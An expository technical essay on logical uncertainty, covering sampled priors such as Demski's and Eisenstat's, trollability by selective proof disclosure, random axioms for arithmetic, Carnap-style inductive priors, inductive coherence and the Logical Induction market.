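Eisenstat's prior rejects only propositional contradictions, so an agent using it treats "everything is P" and "a is P" as unrelated atoms until it learns that the first implies the second. Ordinary conditioning works badly for this agent. Suppose it gives X, "everything is P", probability 1/2, and independently gives each instance probability 1/2. Learning that X implies "a is P" removes half the weight of the worlds where X is true, which halves the odds of X. After the agent learns ten such implications, all of them logical truths, the odds are 1 to 1,024. Learning implications of the form "Y implies X" would raise the odds in the same way. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* generalises this, proving that someone who chooses which true statements to reveal can push a computable prior's beliefs up or down at will.

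Eisenstat avoids this by changing what the agent conditions on. In *An Untrollable Mathematician*, the agent treats each newly proved sentence as the sampler's next draw. As long as X is consistent with the sentences drawn so far, it could be drawn next, so its probability never falls below its weight. A program can compute the agent's beliefs to any accuracy. If the agent eventually learns every theorem, its beliefs converge to a coherent distribution, and the order in which it learns the theorems does not affect the limit.

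This prior is computable but not practical, because its filter has to decide whether propositional sentences are consistent, including all the random clauses just discussed. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* objects that full propositional consistency rules out the doubts that real reasoners clearly have about hard 3-clause formulas. It proposes drawing the consistency checks at random too, as programs with limited running time, and dropping any check that rejects both a sentence and its negation. Without that rule, a weak check could get stuck just as Demski's program can. For example, a check that only compares implications with their parts would accept a, b, "a implies ¬c" and "b implies c" together, and then reject both c and ¬c.

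### Random axioms for arithmetic

One kind of randomly drawn axiom is almost certain to be true. Let C(x), the program-size complexity of the string x, be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Suppose we toss a coin n times to get a string x, then add the axiom "C(x) ≥ n − 1000" to Peano arithmetic. There are too few short programs to print more than a tiny fraction of the n-bit strings, so the axiom is false with probability less than 2^(−1000). By Chaitin's theorem, Peano arithmetic alone cannot prove the axiom when n is large enough. *Random Axioms and Gödel Incompleteness* (2011) raised the question of whether such axioms could prove anything interesting, and Alexander Shen answered it in the comments.

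*The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) shows in general that if the procedure's total risk of adding a false axiom is at most ε, then the probability that it proves any particular previously unprovable sentence φ is also at most ε.

Suppose we add a single axiom stating that a particular string has high complexity, and that for more than a fraction ε of the strings, this axiom would prove φ. Arithmetic can prove, by counting programs, that less than a fraction ε of all strings have low complexity. So it can prove that at least one of the axioms that prove φ is true, even if it cannot prove which one. Since φ follows in every case, arithmetic already proves φ without the new axiom.

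Random axioms can still make proofs shorter. Bienvenu and colleagues show that if ordinary proofs were always at most polynomially longer than proofs using these axioms, the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be equal, which most researchers doubt.

Well-chosen axioms of this form are much more powerful. Let r_n be the alphabetically first string of length n with complexity at least n. Adding the single axiom C(r_n) ≥ n lets arithmetic prove every true Π₁ statement of complexity up to about n, because we can use it to work out how long to wait before concluding that a short program will never halt. But one can add similar axioms for most strings of every length and still not prove a given unprovable φ, so the useful information comes from the choice of string, and choosing strings at random does not provide it.

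Demski's sampler avoids the theorem because it does not require its axioms to be probably true. It can draw φ itself, and it eventually settles every sentence, but it almost surely settles some of them wrongly. Suppose instead that, starting from the Peano axioms, it had a probability c > 0 of keeping only true sentences of arithmetic. List the true sentences. The probability that the sampler keeps the first m of them falls towards c as m grows, so for some m it is below 4c/3. Given those m sentences, every true sentence would have probability above 3/4 and every false one below 1/4.

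The estimates from Demski's program would then eventually identify every true sentence, including every true statement that a particular program halts on all inputs. But with ε = 1/2, the program D from the argument about Π₂ statements halts on every input exactly when these estimates settle on the answer that it does not. So c must be 0, and the finished theory contains a false sentence of arithmetic with probability 1.

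## Whether sampled priors can learn general patterns

A prior that settles some sentences wrongly would be tolerable if evidence corrected the agent's beliefs, which requires the agent to reason from observed cases to unobserved ones. Suppose it has seen a million ravens, all of them black. Under the uniform prior over worlds, which any sampler with sign-flip symmetry produces, the next raven is still black with probability 1/2, because it is black in exactly half of the worlds that fit the observations. Random clauses did change the agent's beliefs about other atoms, but only because each clause links several atoms, and a report about a single raven involves only one.

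### Weighting structures instead of worlds

Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* (1945) requires a prior to treat all individuals alike, so that swapping their names leaves every probability unchanged. The uniform prior meets this requirement, but so do many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates this with four individuals and one property B. The 16 possible worlds fall into five groups according to how many individuals have B. Carnap's preferred measure gives each group the same weight and divides it equally among the worlds in the group.

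| Individuals with B | Worlds | Weight of each world (uniform) | Weight of each world (Carnap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

If the first three individuals have B, two worlds remain, with weights 1/5 and 1/20, so the fourth has B with probability 4/5. In general, a particular record of n individuals in which s have B has probability s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!. Dividing the probability of the record with one more B by this gives

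P(next has B) = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

After a million black ravens, the next one is black with probability 1,000,001/1,000,002.

General laws gain less support from evidence. In a population of N, the law that every individual has B starts with probability 1/(N + 1), and n favourable cases raise it to (n + 1)/(N + 1). Observing a million black ravens in a population of a billion raises the probability that all ravens are black to only about 0.1%, and in an infinite population the probability stays at zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Carnap avoided this problem by measuring support for a law by the probability that its next instance will hold. Hintikka and others later devised priors that give laws positive probability.

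Carnap's measure also depends on the language having only properties. If the language includes a relation between two objects, giving structures equal weights is almost the same as giving worlds equal weights, which is why Fagin got the same limits from both. Adding a single relation, even one unrelated to ravens, therefore brings the probability that the next raven is black back to about 1/2 in a large population.

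The random-worlds method has the same difficulty with samples. Bacchus and colleagues consider an agent that knows that about 90% of the birds in a sample fly. The method still gives probability 1/2 that a bird outside the sample flies, because it treats sampled and unsampled birds as unrelated populations. In a variant, each property has an unknown "propensity" between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely at the start. For a single property, this gives Carnap's formula, because the integral of x^s(1 − x)^(n−s) from 0 to 1 is s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!.

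However, the variant generalizes too readily. Given "all giraffes are tall", it predicts that almost everything is tall, because one propensity governs tallness in all animals. To learn from cases, a prior must make some atoms depend on others, which requires choosing which cases count as alike. In Demski's sampler, the general sentences that happen to be drawn determine which cases those are.

### Nine claims out of ten

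At the MIRI workshop, Paul Christiano pointed out a problem with how Demski's sampler applies a general statistic to particular cases. According to Hahn, the participants wanted an agent to give each claim in a long list a probability of about 0.9 if it learns that 90% of the claims are true, unless logic requires a different value.

Suppose there are 10^100 logically unrelated claims and exactly 90% are true. Given this statistic, the sampler in effect tosses a fair coin for each of the first 2 × 10^99 claims it draws. About half of these come up false, which uses up all the permitted falsehoods, so the rest must be true. The sampler tends to draw short sentences first, so a claim with a short description gets a probability of about 1/2, even if it concerns a hundred-digit number, as long as a short formula specifies that number. If the sampler drew the claims in a random order, each would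 have probability 0.9.

Ten claims are enough to show the effect. Suppose exactly nine are true and the sampler draws them strictly in order of simplicity. The first claim is false with probability 1/2, and then all the others must be true. The second is false only if the first came up true and the second did not, which has probability 1/4. Continuing in this way gives these probabilities of being true:

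1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, …, 511/512, 511/512.

They average exactly 0.9, so the sampler respects the statistic as a whole while misjudging the simplest claims.

This calculation fixes the statistic before the first draw. One objection raised after the workshop was that ordinary conditioning gives a different answer. If the pool contains only the ten claims and their negations, conditioning leaves ten equally likely worlds, and each claim is true in nine of them. That is correct for this pool, but a realistic pool also contains the statistic. The table shows what happens when the statistic or its negation, equally weighted, is drawn after some of the claims.

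| Claims drawn before the statistic | Chance that the statistic ends up true | Probability of the simplest claim if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 9.4% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |

Conditioning on the statistic keeps only the runs in which it is true. If fair coins settled all 10^100 claims, exactly 90% would be true with probability about 2^(−0.53 × 10^100), whereas a sentence that states the statistic has a weight of perhaps 2^(−1000). Almost every run that is kept therefore drew that sentence, or something that implies it, before settling most of the claims.

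The phrase "something that implies it" allows a better defence, because the sampler might have drawn a rule such as "the claim about x is true unless x is divisible by 10". Learning the statistic makes such rules much more probable, and they apply to both simple and complicated numbers. So the claims are probabilistically dependent even though they are logically independent.

Christiano's side asked what happens if the claims follow no rule at all. A theory could still say that the claim Q(x) is true whenever F(x) or G(x) is, where F and G are patternless. If F(x) and G(x) behave like fair coins, Q(x) has probability 3/4, and more elaborate combinations come closer to 0.9. The sampler weakens this effect, because it can also draw Q(x) or its negation directly. If Q(x), F(x), G(x) and their negations all have equal weight, then Q(x) is true

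- for certain if the first draw is Q(x), F(x) or G(x);
- half the time if it is ¬F(x) or ¬G(x);
- never if it is ¬Q(x).

The total is 4/6, or about 0.67 instead of 0.75.

Another reply was that simple claims may deserve special treatment. If a list has a single exception and the rule behind the list is simple, the exception is more likely to be at number 0 or 10^99 than at a random hundred-digit number. This is a good reason to treat short descriptions differently when the agent expects a simple rule, but it doesn't justify assigning probability 1/2 to claims known to be patternless.

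Hahn lists three possible repairs, none of them complete. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent prior that maximises an entropy-like quantity. A naive version is

−sum over φ of μ(φ) × P(φ) × log P(φ),

where μ(φ) is the weight of φ. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign.) At least on a small pool, this version has the same bias. Take ten claims of which nine are true, give the simplest claim and its negation twice the weight of the others, and count only the claims and their negations. At the maximum, μ(φ) × log(P(φ)/(1 − P(φ))) has the same value for every claim, so heavier claims stay closer to 1/2. The simplest claim gets 0.77 and the others 0.91.

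A second proposal is to replace what the agent learns, "90% of the claims are true", with "a claim drawn at random with weights μ is true with probability 90%". The language has no way to refer to μ, so this would require new symbols and a new definition of coherence. The third proposal relies on compression. A patternless list of 1,000 claims, 90% of them true, carries only about 469 bits of information, so a sampler that drew whole groups of claims at once might favour lists with the right proportion.

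### Drawing programs instead of sentences

The program-sampling prior draws whole groups of sentences, since a short program can print a long list. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues use this prior to improve the beliefs of an agent that is still computing. Demski's approximation converges to a coherent prior, but an approximation that merely converges can give a theorem any probability until it finds a proof. Its estimate for a claim about a long computation might therefore become sensible only after the computation has finished.

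Inductive coherence, also called uniform coherence, requires more. Suppose some program prints a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … and needs only polynomial time to reach the nth. The agent's nth round of estimates must then have these properties:

- If every φ_n is a theorem, the nth estimate for φ_n tends to 1.
- If φ_n and ψ_n are always provably equivalent, the difference between their nth estimates tends to 0.
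- If exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is provably true for every n, their nth estimates add up to 1 in the limit.

The proofs may grow far too fast for the agent to find them in time. For example, if a program f can output 0 or 1 but not both, then before the agent can run f(n), it learns to give "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" probabilities that add up to at most about 1.

Sampling programs can learn general patterns because one draw can produce a whole sequence. Suppose a program of L bits lists the theorems φ₁, φ₂, …. Each draw produces the program with probability at least 2^(−L), and round n makes about 2^n draws, so the program almost certainly appears in late rounds. Its output never contradicts anything true, and by then the search has identified the false lists that could have blocked it. The agent therefore accepts the whole list, including φ_n, without a proof of φ_n itself.

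The guarantee covers only logical patterns. If one in ten digits of π is a 7 and no fast method can predict which ones, inductive coherence gives no reason to expect the estimated probability that a given digit is a 7 to be near 10%.

### Whether the program prior can predict observations

Demski has sketched an argument that the program-sampling prior also fails at ordinary empirical prediction. Let S(n) be the claim that the nth toss of a coin lands heads, and suppose the coin lands heads 30% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, some programs have predicted every toss correctly. Even the best method of predicting such tosses has an average log loss of about 0.88 bits per toss, so the surviving programs hold only about 2^(−881) of the original total weight.

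Other programs make no predictions about the first 1,000 tosses and start predicting at the next one. Specifying the number 1,000 takes perhaps 20 bits, so these programs have a weight of about 2^(−20). These untested programs far outweigh the tested ones. Demski acknowledges a gap in the argument. Many programs predict only some of the observed tosses, and the sketch does not show that these cannot correct the forecast, though Demski thinks it very unlikely that they do.

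A second gap is that the argument weights each program only by whether the observations have contradicted it. This is correct if the agent adds its observations to the axioms before starting the sampler. But under ordinary conditioning, even a run that begins with a program that makes no predictions about the tosses counts only if its later draws reproduce all 1,000 of them.

In fact, ordinary conditioning on the ideal program-sampling prior does learn the frequency:

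1. Take a program that turns random bits into tosses of a 30% coin and prints S(n) or ¬S(n) for each. Suppose it is 100 bits long.
2. The first draw starts with this program with probability 2^(−100). No axiom constrains S, so the filter accepts the whole list.
3. The prior therefore gives any record of tosses at least 2^(−100) times the probability that the true coin gives it.
4. So the agent's total expected loss compared with someone who knows the coin, measured in bits of surprise, is at most 100 bits over the whole infinite sequence.

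A standard inequality then implies that the expected squared errors of the forecasts add up to less than 35, so on average fewer than 3,500 forecasts are off by more than 0.1. A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins implies that beliefs about all future tosses together approach the correct ones, including tosses whose numbers have short descriptions. This answers the question that Christiano's side raised about patternless claims, at least for this prior and given enough individual observations.

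The result covers only facts that the axioms leave open, not claims about the digits of π. No program can compute the ideal prior.

### Choosing which proofs to show

Ordinary conditioning has a drawback for computable agents. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* includes a short argument, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, about any computable prior that obeys propositional logic and gives every theorem positive probability. Let A be a sentence with probability strictly between 0 and 1.

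No program can answer "yes" to every theorem of arithmetic and "no" to every refutable sentence while always giving some answer. The test "is P(B | A) above 1/2?" would be such a program if it sorted all these sentences correctly. So it must fail somewhere, and there is a theorem B with P(B | A) at most 1/2. (If the failure is a refutable sentence with a high probability, B is its negation.)

Since B is a theorem, so is "A implies B". Learning this implication multiplies the odds of A by P(B | A), which at least halves them, as with the instances of "everything is P". The post compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, which may make someone doubt the axiom of choice.

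Someone who picks the theorems can repeat the step, and seven steps lower the probability of A from 50% to below 1%. Theorems of the form "not A implies B" raise the odds of A in the same way, and about 14 of these bring its probability back above 99%.

*You can't beat a troll by predicting it* notes that a weaker adversary can succeed with less powerful theorems. If each theorem reduces the odds by 10%, 44 of them reduce the odds a hundredfold. Even without an adversary, an agent could mislead itself by the order in which it looks for proofs, which Demski considers the more serious concern.

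One diagnosis is that the agent ignores how its evidence was selected. Eisenstat's prior in *An Untrollable Mathematician* models each proved sentence as the next random draw. This keeps the probability of an unsettled sentence between its own weight and 1 minus the weight of its negation.

These limits are loose for most sentences. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given value. At most 100 sentences can have a weight of 1% or more, so the guarantee allows the probabilities of nearly all others to swing between 1% and 99%. The agent also never adapts to a selective source. It expects the next sentence to come from the same fixed distribution, however many one-sided proofs it sees.

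For the same reason, Eisenstat's prior learns little from instances. Future draws depend only on which sentences have already appeared, so every observation acts as an added axiom. Demski's argument about silent programs describes this kind of updating. If S(n) and ¬S(n) have equal weight and no other sentence in the pool mentions S, the next instance still has probability 1/2 after a million true ones. Adding a general law to the pool changes little, because the law and its negation are drawn with the same weights after a million instances as after one.

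### A market instead of a sampler

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) sets a precise standard for learning frequencies among logical claims. The test uses a sequence of extremely large powers of 3. The second is 3^27, about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of that many 3s, whose first digit nobody is ever likely to know. By Benford's law, a power of 3 starts with a 1 about 30.1% of the time. An algorithm passes the test if its probabilities for "the nth number starts with a 1" approach this value as n grows.

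The paper's algorithm looks at similar sentences that it has had time to settle and chooses a frequency that holds on the subsets that short programs can pick out. It does not sample theories. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm can pass a general version of the test and also converge to a coherent prior.

*Logical Induction* achieves both. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A separate process slowly lists theorems, and traders buy and sell shares using polynomial-time strategies. The prices must prevent any trader with limited risk from making unlimited profits. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one large trader and sets prices at which this trader neither buys nor sells.

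Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 15 cents. A trader could sell a share for each of many digits at that price and pay out $1 on one share in ten. The average profit would be 5 cents a share, or $50 after 1,000 shares. The criterion forbids unlimited profits, so prices for late digits approach 10 cents if no fast method predicts them. The trader could also bet only on digits number 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, so claims about these digits do not stay at 1/2 just because they have short descriptions.

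The market also learns the logical patterns that inductive coherence requires. In the limit, it predicts sequences of observations at least as well as algorithmic probability does, up to a constant factor. Its prices converge for any program that lists the theorems, so listing them in a selective order cannot make the prices oscillate forever.

In return, the agent gives up a single coherent distribution that it updates by exact conditioning, and its beliefs are coherent only in the limit. They also cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition, so the price of a true general law need not approach $1 even after the agent has seen every instance. Sawin and Demski's result shows that this failure is unavoidable for a computable method that is at least weakly coherent and keeps the probabilities of unproved sentences away from 0 and 1.

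The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it cannot focus its computation on the claims that matter for a decision. Its guarantees describe long-run behaviour, and the known rates of convergence are poor. A designer could set the probabilities for the first million days by hand and still satisfy the criterion, so the criterion guarantees nothing about a particular claim by a particular date.
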